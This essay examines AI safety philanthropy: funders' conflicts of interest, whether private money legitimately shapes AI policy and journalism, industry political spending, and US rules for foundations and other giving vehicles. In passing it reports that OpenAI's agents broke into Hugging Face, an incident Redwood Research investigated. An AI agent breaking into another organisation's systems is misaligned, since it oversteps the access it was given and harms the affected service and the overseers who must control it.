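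Companies can also pay into a fund that someone else runs. OpenAI is one of several companies backing the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, and it says it has no influence on which projects the fund selects. Such a rule stops a company from vetoing a researcher it dislikes, but the company still chooses which funds to support and whether to contribute again. It has more reason to fund alignment research, which it can use in its own products, than an investigation of its conduct, which might only embarrass it.

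Astralis, the pooled fund in the UK and Sweden, avoids the problem by taking no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy, according to Manifund. It has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. This independence is especially valuable because Astralis is considering work on oversight of AI companies. However, the rule prevents it from accepting any of the shares that Anthropic's staff have pledged to charity, which may become one of the field's largest new sources of money. Donors can also still have a financial interest in AI companies, since someone who has never worked for one can own a lot of its shares.

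### Who could put pressure on Redwood?

Stan says Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research paid for the investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026. Because OpenAI itself had brought Redwood in, it is unclear whether Redwood had reason to fear displeasing OpenAI, Coefficient, or both.

A commercial consultancy that depended on contracts with AI companies would have had an obvious reason to soften its findings. Redwood had much less reason to, because Coefficient is giving it more than $70 million over two years and Coefficient's main donors own no OpenAI shares. Redwood could still have paid its staff if OpenAI had disliked the findings and never hired it again, so philanthropic money made it more independent in this respect.

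Even with philanthropic funding, Redwood needed access to internal records and staff that only OpenAI could provide. A group that wants to study unreleased models in future also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that build them. Whether OpenAI could limit the investigation or edit the findings depends on its contract with Redwood, whose terms can't be inferred from who funds Redwood.

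Redwood also depends on funding from Coefficient, whose interests are not entirely neutral. If the nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares still holds them, a report that damaged OpenAI could slightly benefit a fund connected to Redwood's main donors. The link is weak and there is no sign that it influenced anything, but it would give Redwood a reason to be harsh, whereas the usual worry is leniency. A similar incident at Anthropic would test Redwood's independence more, because it would be investigating a company in which Coefficient's donors had invested and where Coefficient's former head now works.

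The grant replaced dependence on the company under investigation with dependence on a donor who had far less at stake in the result. That is an improvement for one investigation, but it is less reassuring for the field if the same donor pays for most of the people who could carry out the next one.

### Grantees who might need to object

Grantees are more likely to think that a funder has backed the wrong research, treated an applicant badly or become too powerful than to object to its share portfolio. If a group gets 80% of its income from that funder, criticising it in public puts most of the group's jobs at risk. The funder may tolerate the criticism, but the group can't be sure of that beforehand.

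Some of the people best placed to report on Coefficient depend on its funding. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, names Coefficient as its primary funder in the middle of an article about where Anthropic employees will give their money. Such funding does not always prevent criticism, since 80,000 Hours has the same main funder and has published grantees' complaints about grantmakers. But complaining about unclear feedback is easier than arguing that one's main funder should have much less influence.

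A disclosure lets readers discount praise, but they can't discount a critical article that nobody wrote.

Funders sometimes react to what grantees say. In October 2026, SFF publicly withdrew the rest of a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements, which it called contrary to its values. SFF didn't describe the statements as criticism of itself, and a private donor may reasonably decline to support someone whose views it finds disturbing. But other grantees will have noticed that a recommendation can be withdrawn within days of its announcement.

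### Can a small field avoid personal ties?

The usual defence of these relationships is that a small expert field can't avoid them. Few people can judge a proposal in AI alignment, and most of them have worked together, gone to the same conferences or applied to the same funders. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. A rule against every tie would leave the decisions to people who don't know the subject. Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI gives this argument some support, because most of the academics recruited for it were unimpressed and it was hard to tell whether they or MIRI had misjudged the work.

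Even in a small field, reviewers need not all have ties to every applicant. Suppose a funder can call on five qualified people, and each has a 40% chance of being too close to a given applicant. If those chances are independent, all five will be too close only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But if all five come from the same research group, they will probably know the same applicants, so having five of them helps little more than having one. Funders can address this by recruiting reviewers from different backgrounds.

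A grantmaker's friends can also give information without making the decision. Karnofsky's housemates could have told Open Philanthropy what they knew about OpenAI while advisers who worked elsewhere judged whether the $30 million grant was justified.

Some newer arrangements give grantees a role in evaluating other grants. In 2026 the company that runs SFF's process asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, according to Manifund. They included FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, both of which SFF had recommended for grants the year before. These organisations know the work well, but they may compete for money and staff with the groups they were judging.

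Lightcone Commons also has a financial conflict of interest. It charges funders up to 5% on top of their grants and passes 2% to its evaluators. If funders paid the full fee on the $45 million expected in the first round, the fifteen evaluators would share $900,000, an average of $60,000 each. The actual amount will be lower because large funders get a discount and the Long-Term Future Fund pays no fee. This share gives evaluators a reason to find more projects worth funding, but not to favour a friend, because they earn it whichever applicants win.

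### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Disclosure means telling others about the conflict. Recusal means leaving the decision to someone else, and divestment means giving up the financial interest.

| Remedy | Funder's shares | Personal tie | Grantee's dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Others can discount the decision | Others can discount the decision | Readers know, but criticism is no safer |
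| Recusal | Works for staff, less well for the main donor | Removes the person's vote | Rarely possible, because the whole group depends on the funder |
| Divestment | Removes the gain if the money doesn't come back | No effect | No effect |

Coefficient Giving uses all three to some extent. Its investigators must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could affect their grants, including family, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update it at least once a year. Its legal team then decides whether telling the approvers is enough, whether an independent reviewer should look at the grant, or whether the investigator must withdraw. The team considers how strong the conflict is and whether another suitable reviewer is available. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list, and failing to disclose a conflict can count against them at work.

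These rules are sensible for employees but less useful when the donors have the conflict, because everyone who might take over the decision also works with the donors' money. The published policy has no rule about the donors' own investments, though the 2025 transfer and the donation of shares to a malaria charity partly make up for that.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and keeps the expert involved, but it helps only if someone acts on it. An approver who learns that an investigator is close to an applicant can ask for a second opinion, but a member of the public can do little except trust the grant less. Recusal is better when another competent person is available, though colleagues may still know what the recused person wants. Divestment is the only one of the three that removes the reason for bias, but it can be expensive, as it was for anyone who sold Anthropic shares in 2025.

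None of them makes it much safer for a grantee to criticise its main funder. A second funder would, as would a multi-year grant paid in full at the start, because the main funder could not withhold the money after an argument.

Coefficient would probably have handled the 2017 OpenAI grant differently under its present rules. The policy discourages seats on grantees' boards, and the legal team would have had good reason to request an independent reviewer or ask Karnofsky to withdraw. But the disclosures would have gone to lawyers and approvers, and Coefficient now publishes only basic information about most grants, so the public might never have learned which of the people involved lived together.

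## Is it legitimate for private money to shape AI policy and debate?

The democratic objection to large-scale philanthropy is that a donor could have more influence over AI policy than anyone should have without winning an election. The objection applies even if the donor has no financial stake in AI, has no friends among the applicants, and is generous and right about the danger AI poses.

### The objection

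Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, sets out the best-known version in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He begins with the American tax deduction for charitable gifts. In his example, Annie and Bill each give $1,000 to the same food bank. Annie pays tax at 15%, so the deduction saves her $150 and her gift costs her $850. Bill is much richer and pays 39%, so the same gift costs him only $610. The state therefore subsidises the richer donor's gift more than the poorer donor's, and it doesn't subsidise gifts from the large majority of taxpayers, who don't itemise their deductions.

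Reich's point weakens the comparison between a philanthropist and a billionaire who buys yachts, because only the philanthropist gets a charitable deduction. Other taxpayers cover part of the cost of a deducted gift, which gives them some claim to ask what the gift is for.

Reich thinks large foundations would be a problem even without the subsidy. Bill Gates would still influence schools far more than other citizens do, and people who disliked his education grants could not vote him out.

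Emma Saunders-Hastings, also a political theorist, is more concerned with the relationships that giving creates. In the podcast interview *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (Wisehart, 2022), she describes two harms that philanthropy can do even when it benefits people. Donors can take control of matters that citizens should decide together, and they can expect the people they help to defer to their judgement. Her example of the first harm is the Gates Foundation's offer to support US states applying for federal education money, provided they followed its priorities. A rich donor's preferences influenced public policy, even though the officials weren't taking bribes and presumably wanted more money for schools.

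Her worry about deference applies more to grantees than to the public. Readers can ignore a funded report on AI risk, but a research group may have to adopt its funder's theory of that risk to stay open.

### Replies to the objection

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) parodies Reich by asking what role books should play in a liberal democracy. Authors, like philanthropists, influence opinion without winning elections, and few people think they need permission. The parody is a good reply to anyone who thinks all unequal influence is illegitimate, but a weaker one to Reich. An author has to persuade readers, while a large funder can pay for research, people who explain it to Congress and journalists who cover the subject.

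Another reply is that foundations are more accountable than they look. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* compares them to federal judges, who never face voters but still respond to public opinion. Reich accepts that reputation can restrain a foundation, but argues in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that this is unwelcome, because a foundation that worries about its reputation will avoid risky experiments. Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024 supports both views. Moskovitz partly blamed controversy for the withdrawal, so criticism did affect a very rich donor, but it also contributed to some unpopular research losing its main funder.

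In a review of a book by the philosopher Theodore Lechterman, Saunders-Hastings points out that her own side's case for leaving decisions to public institutions assumes that they respond to citizens better than philanthropists do. Powerful economic interests, however, often capture those institutions. If AI companies have captured AI policy, removing the philanthropists would not return control to voters.

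### Does one dominant funder pass Reich's test?

Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations, because he thinks they can justify their privileges by supporting a wider range of views than a government would and by paying for long experiments that companies and politicians avoid. His favourite example is Andrew Carnegie, who helped build more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917. Reich describes this as a private project auditioning for public money. Towns had to contribute modest sums, usually 10% a year, and later took over the full cost because citizens wanted the libraries.

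There is a good case that AI safety research is this kind of experiment. Few companies or governments would have paid for it in 2015, and its results were likely to take decades. The British government now helps to pay for such research through the Alignment Project. This suggests the experiment has partly succeeded, although the government might have acted even without the earlier philanthropic funding.

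The field does much worse on range of views. Reich's argument relies on many foundations making different bets, but Coefficient gave 72% of the money in Manifund's table for 2025. Although the table lists 13 funders, the money was as concentrated in 2025 as if it had come from about 1.8 funders of equal size. For the 2026 forecast, the equivalent number is about 3.0. This measure is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share.

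One funder can support several opinions. Coefficient funded MIRI's research despite doubting it, and it gives money to intermediaries that make their own choices. But all of those choices depend on the same couple continuing to give.

Diane Ravitch, an education historian, would once have agreed with Reich about foundations, but her account of education funding is a warning. In *Funding Conventional Wisdom*, Ravitch (2013) wrote that Ford, Carnegie, Rockefeller and a few others used to try diverse ways of improving schools, but became less prominent around 2001. She has called Gates the nation's unelected school superintendent.

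Policy grants raise a further problem for Reich's defence. He wants foundations to offer their results to elected governments, which can adopt or reject them. A funder that also pays some of the staff who advise those governments is helping to judge its own results.

### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to start the year before. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

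Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

Two computer scientists, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, told Politico that the focus on extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. They also feared that a licensing system for advanced AI would protect the leading companies from competition. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group using a foundation to supply Congress with foreign policy experts.

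Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and help smaller ones. Politico also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. This fits poorly with Zwetsloot's denial of screening, but Open Philanthropy said in the same document that the programme valued ideological diversity, and Horizon may have changed its approach after becoming independent.

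Supporters and critics agreed that Congress had too few staff who understood technology. A donor-funded fellow probably made an office less dependent on company lobbyists if the office would otherwise have had no expert. But if Congress would otherwise have hired its own expert, the fellow took the place of a public employee.

It is much harder to find out whether the fellows changed anyone's mind. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service, but this doesn't show whether they influenced legislation. A better test would compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one. If 12 of 20 offices with fellows later backed a licensing bill, compared with 10 of 20 without, the programme might have changed two offices' positions, but a difference that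 small could easily be chance.

### RAND and the executive order

The case that private money has influence is stronger at RAND, a large think tank that received four gifts totaling $28.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on emerging technology. Politico reported another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million that October, and Open Philanthropy gave a further $2.5 million in 2024.

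RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend all of the money Open Philanthropy gave. Saunders-Hastings has suggested limiting tax deductions to gifts without restrictions, because these leave the donor with less control. But the RAND gifts show that donors can still influence how their money is used by choosing who receives it. Open Philanthropy chose Matheny after being impressed by his earlier work, so it could predict roughly how he would use the money.

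In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played an important part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report information to the government (summarised in DailyAI, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order*, 2023). Senator Ted Cruz later wrote to Matheny that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz noted that Matheny had openly acknowledged helping the White House, and that a RAND spokesperson had described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND told Politico that strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis.

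There is therefore good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but little good evidence that the money influenced RAND. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, so the $10.5 million from that month can hardly have paid for much of the drafting. The April gift could have, but Matheny had recently worked in Biden's White House, and officials might have called him even without a grant. The money is more likely to have given him extra staff than to have changed his opinions.

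Voters couldn't remove RAND's funders, but they could elect a president who would revoke the order, as President Trump did in January 2025. That is a democratic check on the result, but it doesn't change whom officials listen to when they write the next order.

### Grants to newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism plans to give newsrooms $10 million by the end of 2027, Semafor reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). The first grants are $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast, and $250,000 for an NPR desk that covers politics, money and power. Tarbell's earlier grants totalled only about $400,000 over four years, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

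Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about $26 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022, with 89% from Coefficient and 8% from Jaan Tallinn.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Kevin Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with the earlier publication of Casey Newton, his co-host on the podcast.

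A firewall can stop a donor from changing a story, but a funder also has influence when it chooses which subjects get more reporters. Tarbell's priorities for the new fund include frontier AI companies and how they and their political allies influence US policy. Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* describes an earlier call for proposals that listed six subjects, including AI policy, labour and China. AI safety donors weren't among them, though a reporter could have proposed covering them under AI policy. One useful test would be whether NPR's new desk investigates Coefficient as readily as it investigates OpenAI.

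AI companies support journalism too. Google is matching $20 million of California's money for local news, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Newsom Announces $20 Million in Grant Funding Matched by Google* (2026). Elected officials approved the state's share and a separate foundation handles applications, so the programme has more public authority than Tarbell's. Microsoft and OpenAI also back a Lenfest Institute programme that helps newsrooms use AI. Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’* describes a $150,000 grant from the programme. Such grants don't fund criticism of AI companies, and a newsroom that builds its products with a company's help may be less willing to criticise it.

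### The "doomer" campaign

In 2025, as the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks accused rich "doomers" of manufacturing public distrust of AI. That accusation combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: donors paid for warnings about AI, their money changed what people believe, and those beliefs are false.

The payments are real, and funders list many of them publicly.

The evidence that AI safety funders changed public opinion is mixed. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. The Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, organised a statement on extinction risk in May 2023. But ChatGPT had also appeared in November 2022, and millions of people were trying it. Pew's figure was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025,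 while Coefficient's annual AI safety commitments doubled. If the money was creating distrust of AI, doubling it had no visible effect on this measure within a year. The money may have changed what people feared or what officials thought, but Pew's question doesn't measure either.

Whether researchers are paid doesn't determine whether they are right, but funding does give readers reason to check the work and ask which opposing research went unfunded. Venkatasubramanian asked better questions about the basis for claims of catastrophe and how likely they were to come true. Answering them requires evidence about AI systems. For example, OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face shows that such systems can take serious unauthorised actions, but not that they will destroy humanity.

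The same rule applies to Sacks. He is a venture capitalist and his position suits technology investors, but that doesn't make him wrong.

The Trump administration's attacks in 2026 offered even less evidence about AI. Forlini (2026) collects several in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of sanctimonious rhetoric, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology dangerous. All three objected to the movement's beliefs without showing that those beliefs are wrong or that a grant changed anyone's mind.

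Forlini also cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and notes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the attacks began. The attacks may have failed or even backfired, but people had many other reasons to worry about AI in 2026.

Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* summarises Reich's view that foundations can act as a counterweight to government orthodoxy. A foundation that funds only opinions the government likes cannot do this, so on Reich's account official hostility can even count in a funder's favour.

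### The industry's political money

A fair comparison sets AI safety funding against industry spending of the same kind. A charitable grant may pay for a laboratory, a fellowship or a newspaper series, whereas lobbyists ask officials for particular decisions and election spending helps or hurts candidates. Critics of AI safety funding often cite it without comparing it to anything, while defenders tend to compare it with the industry's total spending.

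| Kind of spending | Safety funders and their allies | AI companies and investors |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional fellowships | Nearly $3m for Horizon's first group, from Open Philanthropy | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia supported AI fellows in 2023 |
| Journalism | $10m by the end of 2027, through Tarbell | Google's match for California's $20m |
| Federal lobbying | No reliable total | Meta, over $26m in 2025; OpenAI, about $3m |
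| Elections | $20m from Anthropic to Public First Action | $125m raised by Leading the Future in 2025; $65m planned by Meta |

Politico reported in December 2023 that the company-funded fellows were placed in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Anyone who objects to a donor paying congressional staff should object at least as much when the payer is a company that Congress may regulate.

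The lobbying figures come from federal disclosures, and Meta's covers all its lobbying, not just on AI. In the last row, Leading the Future is a political committee that favours light national rules for AI. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The figures date from early 2026 or before, so they miss most of that year's election campaign.

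The two industry sums in the last row add up to more than nine times Anthropic's gift, although Public First Action has other donors. This supports the view that AI safety groups are badly outspent in elections. It doesn't show who has more influence overall, because a $3 million fellowship programme could affect a bill more than $3 million of television adverts. The largest safety-minded contribution in the table also came from an AI company, Anthropic, which doesn't fit the usual account of philanthropists against the industry.

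### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit over its change of structure to ask some of its critics about their funding. It sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to several nonprofits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home, and that OpenAI requested his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, also received a subpoena.

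OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case, and he called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with its critics. The suspicion had some basis, because Musk had paid for AI safety work before, but both groups said he did not fund them.

Kwon's explanation accounts for questions about Musk's money but is less convincing for messages about a state bill, which had little obvious connection to the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

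Legal demands can make secretive funders answer questions, which some of their critics would welcome. But in this case the company under criticism chose whom to question and could afford far more lawyers than they could. A small group may decide that criticising such a company isn't worth the legal bills. If every policy group had to answer the same questions about its donors in a public register, much of the same information would come out without singling out one company's opponents.

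### Could more money backfire?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, supports spending on AI safety policy but worries about how the money will arrive. In *The Flood*, written before Anthropic's listing, he predicts that newly rich AI employees will find only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington that can use their money. If they all give to the same few, the spending will be conspicuous and easy for opponents to attack, and politicians may learn to avoid the subject.

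Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the federal centre that tests AI models. In return, it would have overridden many state AI laws. Leading safety groups rejected the bargain, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran adverts against Trahan. He admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway, but he worries that other politicians will now be afraid to propose compromises.

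His remedy is for donors to fund a wider range of organisations early, so that politicians of different parties, and donors who dislike the present coalition's tactics, have someone to work with. If one group's strategy fails, the others may still be useful.

The backlash is plausible but unproven. Leicht's clearest evidence is that heavy industry spending has already led some candidates to stop talking about AI. Safety money could have the same effect, but the adverts against Trahan are a single case, and nobody has shown that they made anyone else avoid the subject.

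Leicht's remedy would help with Reich's concern about range, provided that the new organisations disagreed and didn't all depend on the same donors. It would do less to answer Saunders-Hastings, who objects that donors' beliefs already count for too much, because Leicht wants Washington groups to represent the beliefs of donors and experts more faithfully. If ten groups each represented a different Anthropic millionaire, politicians would have more positions to choose from, but the millionaires would still be choosing those positions for everyone else.

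## What does the law require of funders?

In US law, a funder's duties depend on the type of legal entity that holds the money, which a rich donor can usually choose. Private foundations have the most duties and philanthropic LLCs the fewest. None of these rules mentions AI safety or requires an assessment of whether a grant made anyone safer.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, enforces most of the rules through excise taxes, which work here as fines for particular acts. The IRS's *Private foundation excise taxes* explains that the first tax applies automatically when a foundation breaks a rule. A foundation can avoid this tax by showing that it had a reasonable excuse and corrected the problem in time, except in cases of self-dealing.

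### Rules for private foundations

A foundation must spend about 5% of its investment assets on charitable purposes each year. These assets are everything it doesn't use directly in its charitable work, counted at market value minus any debt it took on to buy them. A foundation with $1 billion in shares has to pay out about $50 million. If it pays only $30 million, it owes a tax of $6 million, which is 30% of the $20 million shortfall, for each year that the shortfall lasts. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, it owes a further tax of 100% of the remaining shortfall if it still hasn't paid within 90 days of being notified.

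The payout rule limits how long a foundation can delay giving, but the foundation chooses the causes. A foundation can count anything it gives above the required amount towards the next five years, and it can set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects. It can usually also count a payment into a donor-advised fund, where the money may then sit for years. A foundation that distributes far too little can lose its tax exemption. Ezel's *Determination Letter 202550030* (2025), a third-party summary of an IRS letter, describes one such case, in which a well-funded foundation had distributed only a tiny fraction of the required amount.

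The rules on self-dealing restrict business between a foundation and its insiders, generally even at a fair price. The law calls these insiders disqualified persons, and they include the foundation's main donors, its managers, their close families and companies they largely own. If a foundation buys a building from a main donor for $1 million, the donor owes a tax of 10% of the price, or $100,000, for each year until the sale is undone, and another $2 million if it never is. A manager who knowingly took part owes 5%, up to $20,000, according to the IRS's *Taxes on self-dealing*.

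Most personal ties in AI safety fall outside these rules, because friends, housemates and former colleagues are not disqualified persons. A foundation can lawfully give $30 million to a charity on the advice of people who work at the charity.

According to the IRS, Congress limited foundations' business holdings in 1969 because some owners were using foundations to keep control of their companies. A foundation may usually hold up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever insiders own, according to the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*. If a donor has 15% of the votes, the foundation can have 5%. The limit rises to 35% if outsiders control the company, and a foundation may hold up to 2% regardless of how much insiders own. The initial tax is 10% of the value of the excess, but a foundation that receives too many shares as a gift generally has five years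 to sell them.

These limits matter for the money expected from Anthropic. If the seven founders hold equal stakes, each has pledged shares worth about $16 billion. That is about 1.5% of Anthropic's value of $1.10 trillion at the offer price, excluding options and promised shares. By value, a founder could put the whole pledge into a personal foundation without exceeding 2%, but the 2% test also applies to votes. A joint foundation for all seven would hold about 10% ($112 billion) and would also have to count the founders' own votes.

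Foundations also pay a tax on investments risky enough to jeopardise their charitable work. The tax generally doesn't apply to donated shares, so it does little to stop a foundation from keeping almost all its money in one technology company.

### Policy work and grants to non-charities

A private foundation may not spend money on lobbying or on influencing an election, and it can support voter registration only under strict conditions. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* defines lobbying as attempting to influence legislation, including by urging the public to press legislators ("grassroots" lobbying). The IRS makes an exception for nonpartisan analysis and research.

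This rule allows a lot of policy work. Advice on an executive order isn't lobbying under the rule, because an order is not legislation, so RAND's help with President Biden's order on AI would not have counted. A foundation can also support a charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the gift for lobbying. If a charity plans a $1 million project that includes $200,000 of lobbying, a foundation can safely give up to $800,000 towards it.

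Private foundations must supervise grants more closely when the recipient is not a public charity, such as a company, another private foundation or an advocacy group. This duty is called expenditure responsibility. Under the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the foundation must first look into the recipient's history and managers. The recipient then signs an agreement to use the money only for the stated purpose, not to spend it on lobbying or elections, to return anything it misuses, and to report every year on its spending and progress. The foundation must also report details of the grant to the IRS.

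The IRS can be strict about this paperwork. In a 1977 ruling, it taxed a grant that a foundation had left off its annual return, even though the foundation had later corrected the return. But the IRS doesn't judge the results in the progress reports, so a grant would remain lawful even if a research company reported that three years of honest work had failed.

This rule doesn't apply to grants to public charities, which include most established research nonprofits. The law therefore requires a foundation to do more paperwork for a $50,000 grant to a start-up company than for a $50 million grant to a public charity.

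### How the other vehicles compare

The charity that holds a donor-advised fund is called its sponsor. According to the IRS, the sponsor legally controls the money once the donor gives it, but the donor can still advise on grants and investments. In practice, sponsors rarely refuse a lawful recommendation. A 501(c)(4) group is a "social welfare" nonprofit that can campaign for laws. Donors can't deduct gifts to it as charitable contributions.

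| Vehicle | Must it pay out? | Must it name grantees? | Can the public identify the donor? | May it lobby? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes, about 5% of assets a year | Yes, every grant | Yes | No, apart from exceptions such as nonpartisan research |
| Donor-advised fund | No | The sponsor usually does, but not by account | No | Only within the sponsor's limits |
| Philanthropic LLC | No | No | No | Yes |
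| Public charity | No general minimum | Usually, for US organisations given over $5,000 | No | Yes, to a limited extent |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | No | Usually, for US organisations given over $5,000 | No | Yes, without a fixed limit |

Nonprofits list their larger contributors on Schedule B of Form 990. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), private foundations' schedules are open to the public, but public charities can withhold contributors' names. Since 2020, 501(c)(4) groups haven't had to report the names to the IRS, though they must keep a record of them and provide it if the IRS asks.

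A serious argument for this privacy is that people who give to unpopular causes may face harassment or retaliation. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state, even though the reports were meant to be confidential. The argument against it is that the rules give the same protection to a small donor who fears retaliation and a billionaire who can change what Congress hears by paying for much of one side of a policy debate.

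An LLC can fund lobbyists, start-ups and election campaigns from one account, but money put into it is not tax-deductible, at least until the LLC gives it to a charity. Separate laws require disclosure of much federal lobbying and of donations to candidates and political committees, so an LLC's political spending is sometimes more visible than its research grants.

### Following a $10 million gift

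Suppose a donor wants to give $10 million to a research group that is a public charity. The money reaches the group on 15 January 2026, and everyone involved keeps accounts by calendar year. Their returns for 2026 are due in mid-May 2027, but each can get an automatic six-month extension.

| Route | What public filings reveal | What they leave out | Latest normal filing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | The donor's gifts to the foundation, the group's name, the amount and a short purpose | Why the foundation chose the group, and what came of it | Mid-November 2027 |
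| Donor-advised fund | A $10 million grant from the sponsor to the group | Which donor recommended it | Mid-November 2027 |
| LLC | A $10 million contribution on the group's own return | The donor, the LLC and usually the purpose | Mid-November 2027 |

By the last possible date for disclosing the grant, the group will have had the money for 22 months. A reader who wanted to object to a one-year grant would learn of it long after the group had spent it.

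The foundation's return is by far the most useful of the three. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* requires a list of all grants paid during the year, plus those approved but not yet paid, so readers can see some future instalments in advance. But the stated purpose of a grant can be as short as "for fellowships", one of the IRS's own examples. A large foundation pays $130 for each day its return is late, up to $65,000, which is less than 1% of this gift. Deliberate failure to file can be a crime, and a foundation that doesn't file for three years in a row automatically loses its exemption.

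A donor-advised fund can add a much longer delay. If the donor puts $10 million into the account in January 2026 but waits until January 2030 to recommend the grant, the research group receives nothing for those four years. The sponsor may not have to report the grant until November 2031, nearly six years after the donor took the deduction.

An LLC's gift appears in public filings only because the nonprofit that receives it has to file. The nonprofit must list the gift, without publicly naming the donor, unless it can use an exemption for gifts below 2% of its total contributions that year. A $10 million gift would qualify only if the nonprofit had raised more than $500 million. If the LLC had paid a for-profit research company instead, there might be no public filing about the payment.

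A donor can also combine the routes. A foundation that pays $10 million into a donor-advised fund has to name the fund's sponsor as its grantee, and the sponsor later names the research group as its own. No filing then connects the donor to the group, even though the money started in a foundation, the most transparent vehicle.

### Which rules apply to the largest funders?

Coefficient Giving LLC, as an adviser, generally has no grants of its own to report. Good Ventures Foundation is subject to all the rules for private foundations. If it paid the first instalment of FAR.AI's $28.7 million grant in 2025, its return for that year should list the payment and the remaining balance. If the Silicon Valley Community Foundation instead paid from a donor-advised fund, the grant to FAR.AI would appear on the community foundation's return, without Tuna's or Moskovitz's name, and not on Good Ventures'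 return.

Manifund calls SFF a "virtual fund". SFF organises the choice of grants, a separate company administers the process, and Tallinn and Moskovitz supply the money. The legal duties therefore depend on which account each donor pays from. Tallinn is Estonian, and a gift he made from his own bank account abroad would not appear in any US foundation's return.

The OpenAI Foundation is the renamed nonprofit that started OpenAI in 2015. It has filed its returns as a public charity, and as long as it keeps that status, it is exempt from both the 5% payout and the limit on business holdings. When its stake was worth $130 billion, a private foundation of the same size would have had to pay out about $6.5 billion a year. By late September 2026 the foundation had paid nearly $200 million, about 3% of that amount. Its 26% stake would also have exceeded the ordinary 20% limit on a private foundation's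 business holdings, and a charity controlling a large company is close to what Congress wanted to prevent in 1969.

The foundation's defenders could reply that a 5% rule would have forced a new grantmaking team to spend billions before it knew what to fund, or to sell shares it needs for its influence over OpenAI. That is a good reason for a slow first year, but it weakens with each further year. The law sets no deadline for the foundation to speed up.

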